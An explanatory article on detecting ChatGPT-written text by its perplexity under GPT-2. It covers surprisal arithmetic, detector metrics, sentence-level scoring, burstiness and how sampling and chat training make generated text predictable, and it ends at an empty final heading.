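# Detecting ChatGPT text by its perplexity under a small language model, and the fall in perplexity where generated text begins

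## Tokens, surprise and perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with a lower value meaning a better prediction. Developers use it to compare language models, and it can also help detect machine-generated text. Text from programs such as ChatGPT tends to be easier for other language models to predict than human writing is. Low perplexity is therefore only a hint that a machine wrote the text.

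In a typical case, a teacher wants to know whether a chatbot wrote an essay. A chatbot picks each word according to a set of probabilities, but the company that runs it does not share them. The teacher can instead use a laptop to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that anyone can download. GPT-2 probably had no part in writing the essay, but it can measure how predictable each stretch of the text is.

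### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common words are one token each, while a rare word such as "trustworthily" breaks into several. The tokens before a given position are its prefix. The model uses the prefix to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from the vocabulary, appends it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program runs it through the model and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.

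Surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, a token with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91, and a token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token, and any long text is wildly improbable. Surprisals add instead of multiplying, which makes it easy to correct for length: divide the total by the number of tokens. The resulting average is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity:

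$$\text{PPL} = e^{(s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_T)/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, given its prefix. A model that split its probability evenly among $k$ tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of exactly $k$, so perplexity can be read as the average number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among. Perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 50,000. The perplexity of ordinary prose is much closer to 1. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that a large version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 or 16.44 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, depending on how much of the preceding text each prediction can use.

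Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, and the second and third are often nearly certain once the first is known, which lowers the average surprise per token. Perplexities from models with different vocabularies are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same text.

Take four tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02.

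| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Perplexity up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 7.95 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.00025. The surprisals sum to 8.29, their average is 2.07, and the exponential of the average is about 7.95. This is close to the value for a choice among eight equally likely tokens at every position, although none of the four positions had such a distribution.

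Almost half of the total surprisal comes from the last token. Without it, the perplexity is 4.31. If the last token had had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity of all four would have been 3.56, and with a probability of 0.001 it would have been 16.8. The same token matters much less in a longer text. Changing one probability from 0.5 to 0.02 multiplies the perplexity of four tokens by 2.24, that of a twenty-token sentence by 1.17, and that of a hundred-token paragraph by 1.03. Scoring a document sentence by sentence therefore gives noisier results than scoring longer passages.

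A single odd word can have a large effect in real text too. *HowkGPT* (Vasilatos, Alam and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector of machine-written homework that runs on GPT-2, replaces "responsibly", ChatGPT's default choice in one sentence, with "trustworthily". The perplexity rises to 3.2 times its former value. Over ten tokens, a rise of that size would mean that the passage had become roughly 110,000 times less probable. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the rise reflects the change in wording, and perplexity does not measure whether a sentence makes sense or is true.

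### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

GPT-2 is a plain language model. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI feared misuse and at first released only a version with 117 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. No human labelled the training text, according to Hugging Face's description of the model. GPT-2 thus learned which words tend to follow others on the web, but was not trained to be helpful.

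OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series in two stages. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that estimates how highly a person would rate an answer, and trained ChatGPT to produce answers with high estimated ratings. A chat model is a model that has had this kind of training, to follow instructions and please human raters.

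Given a question, a plain language model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. A chat model also writes one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but extra training has changed which tokens get high probabilities, so it answers the question. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Another language model can predict such stock phrases.

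"ChatGPT" has referred to many models since 2022, and results for one may not hold for the next. The evidence on GPT-2 as a detector comes largely from tests on early versions of ChatGPT. Even *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a broad comparison of detectors, used generated text from only two models in its perplexity tests, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, a small open model.

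### Which model does the scoring

The model that wrote a text is its generator. The obvious way to test a text is to compute its probability under the suspected generator, as some early detectors did. Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, give two reasons to avoid this: the generator may be unknown, and outsiders usually do not know the exact version of a model that a company offers only over the internet. Vasilatos and colleagues could not use this method for ChatGPT because computing perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not give them for the models behind ChatGPT.

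Both teams therefore scored every text with a reference model, which is usually small, open and different from the generator. GPT-2 is the classic choice. Using a different model changes what the score means. The generator's own probabilities help show whether that model would have written the text. GPT-2's probabilities show only how closely the text follows patterns that GPT-2 learned from the web, and text by any author can follow them closely. Researchers have found that chat-model text usually does, but the definition of perplexity does not guarantee it.

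Even with access to the generator, someone testing a text usually can't reproduce the probabilities behind it, because they depend on the user's request, which the tester seldom has. Baidya and colleagues therefore removed the questions from their collection of questions and answers, so that their detectors received each answer alone, as they would in use.

### From a score to a verdict

The simplest detector compares a text's perplexity, such as the 14 above, with a threshold and labels every text that scores below it as generated. Two rates measure how well this works, as defined in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). The true positive rate is the share of generated texts that the detector labels as generated. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels as generated. In a school, a false positive may mean an accusation against a student who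 did the work.

Raising a perplexity threshold catches more generated texts but also flags more human ones, and it is hard to guess in advance how steeply the two rates will rise. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports results for GLTR, an older tool that checks how high each token ranks among a language model's predictions. Unlike with perplexity, a high GLTR score points to a machine. At a threshold of 0.5, which looks like a natural midpoint, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts. It flagged 21.0% at 0.75 and only 0.05% at 0.95. A threshold's false positive rate is therefore unknown until someone has tested it on human texts of the kind at issue. Vasilatos and colleagues even fitted separate thresholds to different categories of homework question.

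To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random generated text as more likely to be generated than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Baidya and colleagues tested a detector on ChatGPT's answers, using the small GPT-2 as their reference model. They first treated high perplexity as a sign of generated text and did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.09. Reversing the ranking raised it to 0.91.

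An AUROC of 0.91 means that the detector ranks a random generated text as more likely to be generated than a random human text 91% of the time, not that 91% of its accusations are correct. Suppose that one human text in ten is so formulaic that it has a lower perplexity than every generated text, and that the other nine all have a higher one. A random generated text then has a lower perplexity than a random human text nine times in ten, so the AUROC is 0.90. Yet any threshold high enough to catch even one generated text also flags all the formulaic human ones, which makes the false positive rate at least 10%. If the school tolerates a rate of only 1%, the detector can't catch any generated texts.

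Some real detectors come close to this invented one. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that, on one task, found fewer than 20% of the generated texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Even two detectors that both score 0.99 may differ greatly for a user, according to *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023). The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no school or newspaper would accept. Conversely, *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) warns that a detector with a higher AUROC can perform no better than another at the low false positive rates where people would use them.

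For these reasons, Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, chose the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate as their main measure and kept AUROC as a secondary one. That order is better for anyone who has to act on the result. AUROC remains useful for the narrower purpose of showing whether a score carries any information about authorship.

How much the teacher can learn about the essay from GPT-2 depends on three questions. Do human and chat-model texts differ enough in perplexity for a threshold to separate them? If a student wrote the opening and a chat model the rest, does the score reveal the boundary where the generated text begins? And are the scores of the first few sentences reliable, given that the model has almost no prefix to work from? The last two questions are linked. In ten-sentence texts that ChatGPT had continued from a human opening, Kushnareva and colleagues found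 that perplexity often drops at the boundary. They also found high perplexities in the first couple of sentences across all their texts, so an early fall in perplexity may mark a change of author or just the end of those first sentences.

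## How GPT-2 scores each sentence

To score an essay sentence by sentence, the teacher runs GPT-2 over the whole text once and calculates each sentence's perplexity from the output with simple arithmetic. Kushnareva and colleagues scored their ten-sentence texts this way, using GPT-2 and four newer models in turn as the reference model. Small choices in the procedure, such as how much preceding text the model is given, can change a sentence's perplexity severalfold.

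### The procedure

The program first splits the text into tokens. Most of GPT-2's word tokens include the space before the word, so "museum" at the start of a text and "museum" in the middle of a line are different tokens with different probabilities. The program also records each token's position in the text so that it can later assign tokens to sentences.

The program then passes the whole sequence through GPT-2. One run is enough, since the model outputs a prediction after every token. Each prediction is for the next token, so the program must shift the list of predictions by one place against the list of tokens before it looks up any probabilities. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026) describe this step in *DWT-Fusion*, which presents a detector that treats a text's token scores as a signal, like a sound wave.

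Only after the run does the program split the text into sentences. For a sentence whose $n$ tokens have surprisals $s_1,\dots,s_n$, it computes the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

The mean surprisal is the sentence's log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. The standard deviation measures how much surprisal varies between tokens. Surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 2.6.

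```
text   = clean(document)
tokens = START + tokenize(text)
P      = GPT2(tokens)                # one run, one prediction per position

for each position i after START:
    s[i] = -ln( P[i-1][ tokens[i] ] )    # surprisal of the actual token

for each sentence in split(text):
    S    = the s[i] of the tokens in that sentence
    mean = average(S)                # log-perplexity
    sd   = standard_deviation(S)
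    ppl  = exp(mean)
```

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the first generated sentence from the mean and standard deviation of each sentence's surprisals. Perplexity often peaks at a plot twist in a human story, and the fall afterwards resembles the start of generated text. The researchers think strong classifiers can tell the two apart because they also use the standard deviation, which measures how much the surprisals vary within a sentence. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from one trained classifier that gave weight to drops in both the mean and the standard deviation.

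### A worked example

Suppose an essay opens with "The museum closed in March. It reopened in June." and each word and full stop is one token. The surprisals in the table are invented. The second sentence appears again in the last row, scored as if it were the whole document.

| Sentence | Surprisals | Mean | Standard deviation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closed in March. | 3.0, 7.4, 4.9, 1.9, 2.8, 1.0 | 3.50 | 2.11 | 33.1 |
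| It reopened in June. (with prefix) | 1.6, 3.4, 0.9, 2.1, 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.01 | 5.5 |
| It reopened in June. (alone) | 3.1, 8.4, 1.5, 3.3, 0.7 | 3.40 | 2.68 | 30.0 |

The second sentence's perplexity is more than five times as high without its prefix, although its wording is the same. Most of the increase comes from "reopened", which is easier to predict after a sentence about a closed museum than after "It" alone. The month is also harder to predict without the earlier mention of March.

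The perplexity of the two sentences together is 14.6, the exponential of the average negative log-probability over all eleven tokens. Averaging the two sentence perplexities instead gives 19.3, because the less predictable sentence has more influence on the result. The "average perplexity" in a paper may be calculated either way.

Keeping the prefix is usually better, and Kushnareva and colleagues kept it. People and machines both write a sentence to follow the ones before it, and without the prefix GPT-2 has to predict pronouns and repeated names without seeing the earlier mentions. The drawback is that early sentences have a shorter prefix than late ones, which contributes to the high scores at the start of a document. Scoring every sentence alone removes this difference, but then GPT-2 has no context for any of them.

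### The first token and long texts

The first token of a text has no prefix, so GPT-2 makes no prediction for it. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu leave it out, so a text of $n$ tokens yields $n-1$ surprisals. The example above instead starts the text with the marker that separated documents in GPT-2's training data, after which GPT-2 predicts how a document begins. Without the marker, the first sentence in the example loses the surprisal of 3.0 for "The", and its perplexity rises from 33.1 to 36.6. Losing one token hardly matters in a long document scored in one piece, but it matters more when a program scores each sentence alone, because every sentence then loses a token and a one-token sentence has no score.

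GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 750 words of English, so it can't read a long text in one pass. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu cut every text off after 512 tokens, which saves memory and time. This may be harmless for judging whole texts, but a teacher who did the same would miss generated text that begins on the third page.

The usual solution is a sliding window. Baidya and colleagues used a window of 512 tokens and a stride of 256. With these settings, the program first scores tokens 1 to 512, then moves 256 tokens along and runs the model on tokens 257 to 768. In the standard version of the method, it keeps only the surprisals of tokens 513 to 768 from the second run, because the first run already covered the others. Each new token therefore has at least 256 tokens of prefix. A stride of one token would give every token the longest possible prefix, but Hugging Face notes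 that this requires a separate run of the model for each token.

The Hugging Face guide gives two perplexities for GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia articles because it tests different amounts of overlap between windows. The perplexity is higher with windows of 1,024 tokens that do not overlap. Moving the window by only 512 tokens at a time lowers it, because the tokens just after each cut then have a longer prefix.

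Some detectors treat each window as a separate document. In *C-HAT-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors for Chinese text, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored windows of 512 tokens and averaged the scores. After testing several strides, they chose 256 for the detectors that need no training. Averaging works for judging a whole document but is less suitable for scoring sentences, because a sentence in an overlap gets two scores, one with plenty of prefix and one with perhaps none.

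### Line breaks, headings and short sentences

Text copied from a PDF file often has a line break at the end of every printed line. GPT-2 treats a line break as a token, and an improbable one in the middle of a sentence. If a break with a surprisal of 7 fell between "reopened" and "in", the perplexity of the second sentence would rise from 5.5 to 13.2. The word after the break might also become less probable, because it would no longer have a space in front. A program should therefore turn single line breaks into spaces before scoring.

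The sentence splitter relies on full stops, so it mishandles most headings and lists. In one recipe from the data of Kushnareva and colleagues, the first "sentence" consists of the title and the entire list of ingredients, and the next is "Preheat oven to 350 degrees." Comparing the perplexities of these two gives little evidence of who wrote them. The splitter can also divide dialogue in the wrong place. In a story from the same collection, it cut between a full stop and the closing quotation mark, so the mark became the first token of the next sentence.

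Such flaws matter most when they affect one kind of text more than the other. If the human essays come from PDF files and the generated ones from a chat window, a detector may measure differences in line breaks, so both need the same cleaning. Yang and colleagues removed leftover formatting codes and web markup from the generated texts in their benchmark, along with outputs that were clearly cut off early.

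Perplexity is unreliable for very short sentences, even in a clean text. "Drain and set aside." has about five tokens. If surprisals are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of five tokens has a standard error of 0.9, which changes the perplexity by a factor of 2.4 in either direction. For twenty tokens the factor is 1.6. The standard deviation of a sentence's surprisals is also unreliable when the sentence is short. With a single scored token it is always 0, so the sentence looks perfectly regular.

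Researchers mostly deal with short sentences by setting a minimum length. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu discard texts of fewer than five words and signals with fewer than four values. Someone who needs a score for every part of an essay can instead merge a short sentence with its neighbour, but this locates a boundary less exactly.

### Token ranks

A detector can use a token's rank instead of its probability. The most probable token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each token green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Generated text is mostly green and yellow, while human text has more red and purple. The tool also displays each token's probability and the entropy of each prediction, which measures how widely the model spread its probability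 over the vocabulary.

Counting colours limits the influence of any single token. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total surprisal, but only one to the count of purple words. In a test on 300 texts, a classifier that used the shares of the four colours under GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.87. One that used the average probability reached 0.71, and its results varied widely between sets of test texts.

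The test suited the method, however, because two of the three generated sources came from the largest GPT-2, one of them limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A smaller GPT-2 will give such tokens high ranks. Gehrmann and colleagues also asked 35 students to pick out the generated texts, and the students' accuracy rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. The students always saw the coloured texts second and after a short tutorial, so practice may explain some of the gain.

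GLTR still worked on early ChatGPT text. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that its AUROC was 0.99 on essays, 0.94 on news, 0.90 on reviews and 0.88 on answers to questions. At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flagged 2% of the human essays but 20% of the human reviews. In *Who Writes What*, it flagged almost every human text at nominally the same threshold, so a threshold from one study can be useless in another.

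### Burstiness

Burstiness is the spread of perplexity between the sentences of a document. *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, by Edward Tian of GPTZero, a commercial detector that used the measure until autumn 2023, defines it more loosely as how much writing patterns and perplexities vary over a whole text. The reasoning is that generated text should be less bursty, because a language model picks every word by the same rule, while people vary their sentences. But the same rule can still give uneven perplexity, since some sentences have harder content than others, so whether generated text is less bursty has to be measured.

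One way to compute burstiness is to divide the standard deviation of the sentence perplexities by their mean (the coefficient of variation), which makes texts with different overall perplexity comparable. In the museum example, the perplexities of 33.1 and 5.5 give a burstiness of 0.72. If the program scores each sentence on its own, the perplexities are 33.1 and 30.0, and burstiness is only 0.05. High scores at the start of a document can therefore make a text look bursty, especially if it is short.

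*To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) uses "burstiness" in a second sense. It applies the coefficient of variation to the ranks or probabilities of single tokens, on the grounds that comparing whole sentences is too coarse. This measure is closer to the standard deviation within a sentence that Kushnareva and colleagues used. From here on, burstiness refers to differences between sentences.

Baidya and colleagues measured burstiness with the small GPT-2 on up to 15 sentences per text. It was among the most useful of more than 60 features in their combined detector, and they credit it with helping the detector carry over from one generator to another. They trained a random forest, a common type of classifier, on Mistral-7B's answers and tested it on ChatGPT's. Its AUROC was 0.634 with 22 simpler features and 0.885 with the larger set. These results are consistent with their claim but do not prove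 it, because the larger set added about 40 features at once, including the average sentence perplexity and a count of phrases typical of chat models. The contribution of burstiness alone remains unknown.

### Learning a threshold

Whatever the score, someone still has to decide where to draw the line. Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, did this for restaurant reviews, most of them no longer than two sentences. They had up to 1,000 human reviews, after dropping those with fewer than 11 words, and 395 that ChatGPT had written on request. Their procedure has four steps:

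1. Split the labelled reviews into a training set and a test set.
2. Compute the perplexity of each training review with GPT-2.
3. Try different thresholds on the training set and keep the one with the highest F1 score.
4. Label each test review as human if its perplexity is above that threshold, and as generated otherwise.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged texts that are generated, and recall ($R$) is another name for the true positive rate.

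The human reviews had an average perplexity of 84 and ChatGPT's an average of 34. The threshold classified 84% of the test reviews correctly, but it flagged 11% of the human reviews and missed 22% of ChatGPT's. In a second experiment, ChatGPT rephrased the human reviews instead of writing its own. Its texts had an average perplexity of 47, and accuracy fell to 69%. The detector flagged 28% of the human reviews, although they came from the same collection as before, presumably because catching the rephrased texts required a higher threshold. These results date from the first months of ChatGPT. The same team also trained a classifier directly on the words of the reviews, which was more accurate in both experiments, at 98% and 79%.

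The averages also include some extreme values. One of the reviews that ChatGPT wrote on request had a perplexity of 1,732, more than twice the highest human value of 840. That one text accounts for about an eighth of the average of 34 across 395 reviews. Averaging log-perplexities or taking the median avoids this distortion. Baidya and colleagues capped perplexity at 10,000 to limit the effect of such outliers.

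Baidya and colleagues chose thresholds by Youden's J rather than F1. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and, unlike F1, does not depend on the proportion of generated texts in the collection. Choosing a threshold by either measure does not limit the rate of false accusations. A school that tolerates a false positive rate of 1% would do better to set the threshold so that it flags 1% of a large set of human essays, no matter how many generated essays it misses.

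A fair test of a threshold needs texts that were not used to set it, whichever target the threshold was chosen to meet. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu set their thresholds on 30% of their data and measured performance on the other 70%. When Yang and colleagues tested how trained detectors transfer to new conditions, they used the labels of each test set to pick its best threshold. The accuracies they report are therefore a best case, which a teacher with unlabelled essays could not count on reaching.

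A perplexity threshold also applies only to the reference model it was set for. Tian's rule of thumb is that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not human, but that figure comes from GPTZero's own model. The human-written reviews in Mitrović and colleagues' study averaged 84 under GPT-2. Because a few very high values pull an average up, most of the reviews probably scored below 85, and a teacher who applied Tian's rule to GPT-2 scores would have wrongly suspected their writers.

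## Why one model finds another model's text predictable

Chat-model text usually gets a lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human essays do, even though OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text that people had written. This is because perplexity depends on how varied an author's word choices are as well as on how closely GPT-2's probabilities match those choices, and a chat model's choices tend to be less varied than a person's.

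### Entropy plus mismatch

Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the source of a text, human or machine, puts token $x$ next after a given prefix. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to the same token. A generator computes $Q$ explicitly. No person does, but for human writing $Q(x)$ can stand for the share of writers who would continue the prefix with $x$. Token $x$ turns up with probability $Q(x)$ and then has a surprisal of $-\log P(x)$. Averaging over the vocabulary gives the expected surprisal, which splits into two parts because $\log P(x) = \log Q(x) - \log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$:

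$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log P(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x)}_{H(Q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

The first part, $H(Q)$, is the entropy of the source, the surprisal that would remain even if the reference model had exactly the right probabilities. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra surprisal from the mismatch between $P$ and $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Their sum is the cross-entropy. Averaged over all the positions in a text, the cross-entropy is the text's expected log-perplexity, although the value for any single text will be somewhat above or below it.

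Generated text therefore scores lower than human text when the reduction in entropy is larger than any increase in mismatch. Suppose only three words can follow "The city is", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Source | "big" | "large" | "vast" | Entropy | Mismatch | Expected surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
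| Chat model A | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| Chat model B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| The reference model itself | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 | 2.8 |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Chat model A matches the reference model less closely than the human writers do, by 0.17 nats (the unit of surprisal when the logarithms are natural). But its entropy is 0.48 nats lower than theirs, so its text is still more predictable to the reference model. Its text even has a lower perplexity than text sampled from the reference model itself. A low perplexity therefore does not show that a text resembles what GPT-2 would have written.

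Chat model B is exactly as repetitive as A, but the word it uses most is the one the reference model gives the lowest probability. Its text therefore has a perplexity of 4.5, higher than the 3 that would result from giving all three words equal probability. A chat model's stock phrases lower the perplexity of its text only if the reference model also gives them a high probability.

A similar reversal may have happened with early generators. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a 2008 study of fake text that found the opposite of what they did, and they attribute the change to better language models. A crude generator can produce word sequences that rarely occur in real writing, and that mismatch could easily outweigh any regularity in its output.

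Nobody can separately measure the entropy of human text and a model's mismatch with it, because each prefix in a real document has only one continuation. The average surprisal of human text under a model is an upper limit on the text's entropy, because mismatch can only raise the surprisal. A generator's entropy is easy to compute if the tester has access to its probabilities.

The accuracy of the best possible detector depends on a different mismatch, the one between the human writers and the generator. According to *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), the error of the best possible test falls roughly as $\exp(-nD)$ for a text of $n$ independent tokens, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the generator from the human source. Between the human writers and chat model A, $D$ is 0.47, so twenty tokens would reduce the error to around 0.0001. But that test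 requires the probabilities of both sources. A teacher with GPT-2 has neither, and a perplexity threshold uses only part of the difference between the two sources.

### Does a model pick the most likely word?

Chat programs normally draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities, often after adjusting them. A popular explanation for low perplexity wrongly assumes that language models always pick the most likely word. In the example, a source that always wrote "big" would have an entropy of zero and a perplexity of 2.0, the lowest any source could get.

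The most common adjustment is temperature. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature $T$ of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. As $T$ approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the reference model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and the perplexity of its text falls from 2.8 to 2.5.

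Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. With $p$ at 0.75, "vast" drops out of the example and the perplexity is 2.4. The paper also argues that always aiming for the most probable text is the wrong approach to open-ended writing. Text from beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, fell into endless repetition.

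Generated text can be more or less predictable than human text, depending on these settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to generate a counterpart to each one under 37 settings. The table gives the average perplexity for some of these settings.

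| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 (no adjustment) | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 |
| Top-k, 10 tokens | 5.0 |
| Top-k, 1,000 tokens | 73.7 |
| Top-p, 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 19.1 |

Without any adjustment to the sampling, the model's text was much less predictable than the human text. The exact point at which it becomes more predictable is uncertain, because a few extreme texts probably distort some of the averages. For instance, sampling from the top 50 tokens gave a higher perplexity (16.0) than sampling from the top 100 (11.1). Such distortion is far too small to explain the trend with temperature. The model's text became predictable only when the sampling favoured likely tokens, so machine writing is not inherently predictable.

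Unadjusted text is so unpredictable because errors accumulate. The vocabulary contains thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability, and in a long text the program eventually draws one. The model must then continue from a strange prefix, so it spreads its predictions more widely, which makes another odd token more likely. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that in plain language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the entropy of the models' own text rose as the text grew longer, while their average surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already described such a rise in GPT-2.

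Larger models hardly help with ordinary prose. At the rate that Cao and colleagues consider typical, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data. Developers therefore lower the sampling temperature or exclude the least likely tokens, and both make the text more predictable.

### How chat training narrows the choice

Chat training also contributes, by concentrating the model's probabilities before sampling settings adjust them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this effect with the branching factor, which is the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. Like perplexity, it represents a number of equally likely choices. They compared plain and chat versions of the Llama models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Chat training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer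 it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

Dividing the branching factor by 2 to 5 lowers the entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats, so the mismatch with GPT-2 would have to grow by the same amount to cancel the effect. Concentrating probability on fewer tokens also makes temperature matter less. When Yang, Li and Holtzman removed the usual sampling restrictions in a test of science questions, accuracy fell by 19% for the plain Llama-3-70B but only 3% for its chat version. Because a chat model has few plausible tokens at each step, its text can stay predictable even at a temperature of 1.

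The text from Yang, Li and Holtzman's base models became more predictable as it went on, whereas the text from Cao and colleagues' base models became less predictable. This is probably because Yang, Li and Holtzman used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, and Cao and colleagues did not. The two studies agree on the effect of chat training. Cao and colleagues found that it makes a model's text more regular (lower entropy) and makes the model worse at predicting human text (higher average surprisal).

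A lower entropy under the generator does not guarantee a lower perplexity under another model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested more directly whether chat training lowers the perplexity of a model's text under another model. They used two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the plain model of the other family scored them. The perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from 8.2 before chat training to 4.9 after the first stage (2.11 to 1.58 nats per token). The perplexity of OLMo-2's stories fell less, from 6.8 to 5.7. The models are small, and the scoring model was given each story's prompt, which a teacher usually does not have.

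Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable. Asking for a story that the model would give a probability of under 10% did not work, since only 11 of 29 stories were less predictable than their ordinary counterparts. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 more than doubled the perplexity, but one of the four resulting stories that the researchers rated for quality contradicted itself.

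In both families, almost all of the fall in the outside model's surprisal came at the first stage, in which the model imitates sample conversations. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers that raters have ranked, and it lowered the surprisal no further. Yet Yang, Li and Holtzman found that DPO reduced the branching factor of the same OLMo-2 model by 20.5% on a story-writing task, after a 42.3% reduction at the first stage. If both results hold for the same stories, DPO lowered the entropy and raised the mismatch by about as much, so the text became more regular in a way that did not help an unrelated model predict it.

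A later stage can matter more than the first. In the larger OLMo-2 model, with 13 billion parameters, the first stage reduced the branching factor by 14.9% and DPO reduced it by 25.6%. The training data may be as important as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages with different data, and measured how much 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The version whose examples came from only two other models lost 62% of this diversity at the first stage and 4% at DPO. The version with more varied examples lost 38% at the first stage and 23% at DPO.

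However, answers can resemble each other and still be worded unpredictably. On story prompts, the first version's answers became much more alike in meaning while their words and phrases became more varied. Sixteen stories with the same plot may each have a fairly high perplexity. Of these measurements, the branching factor and the outside model's surprisal are most directly related to perplexity.

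### Do raters prefer predictable text?

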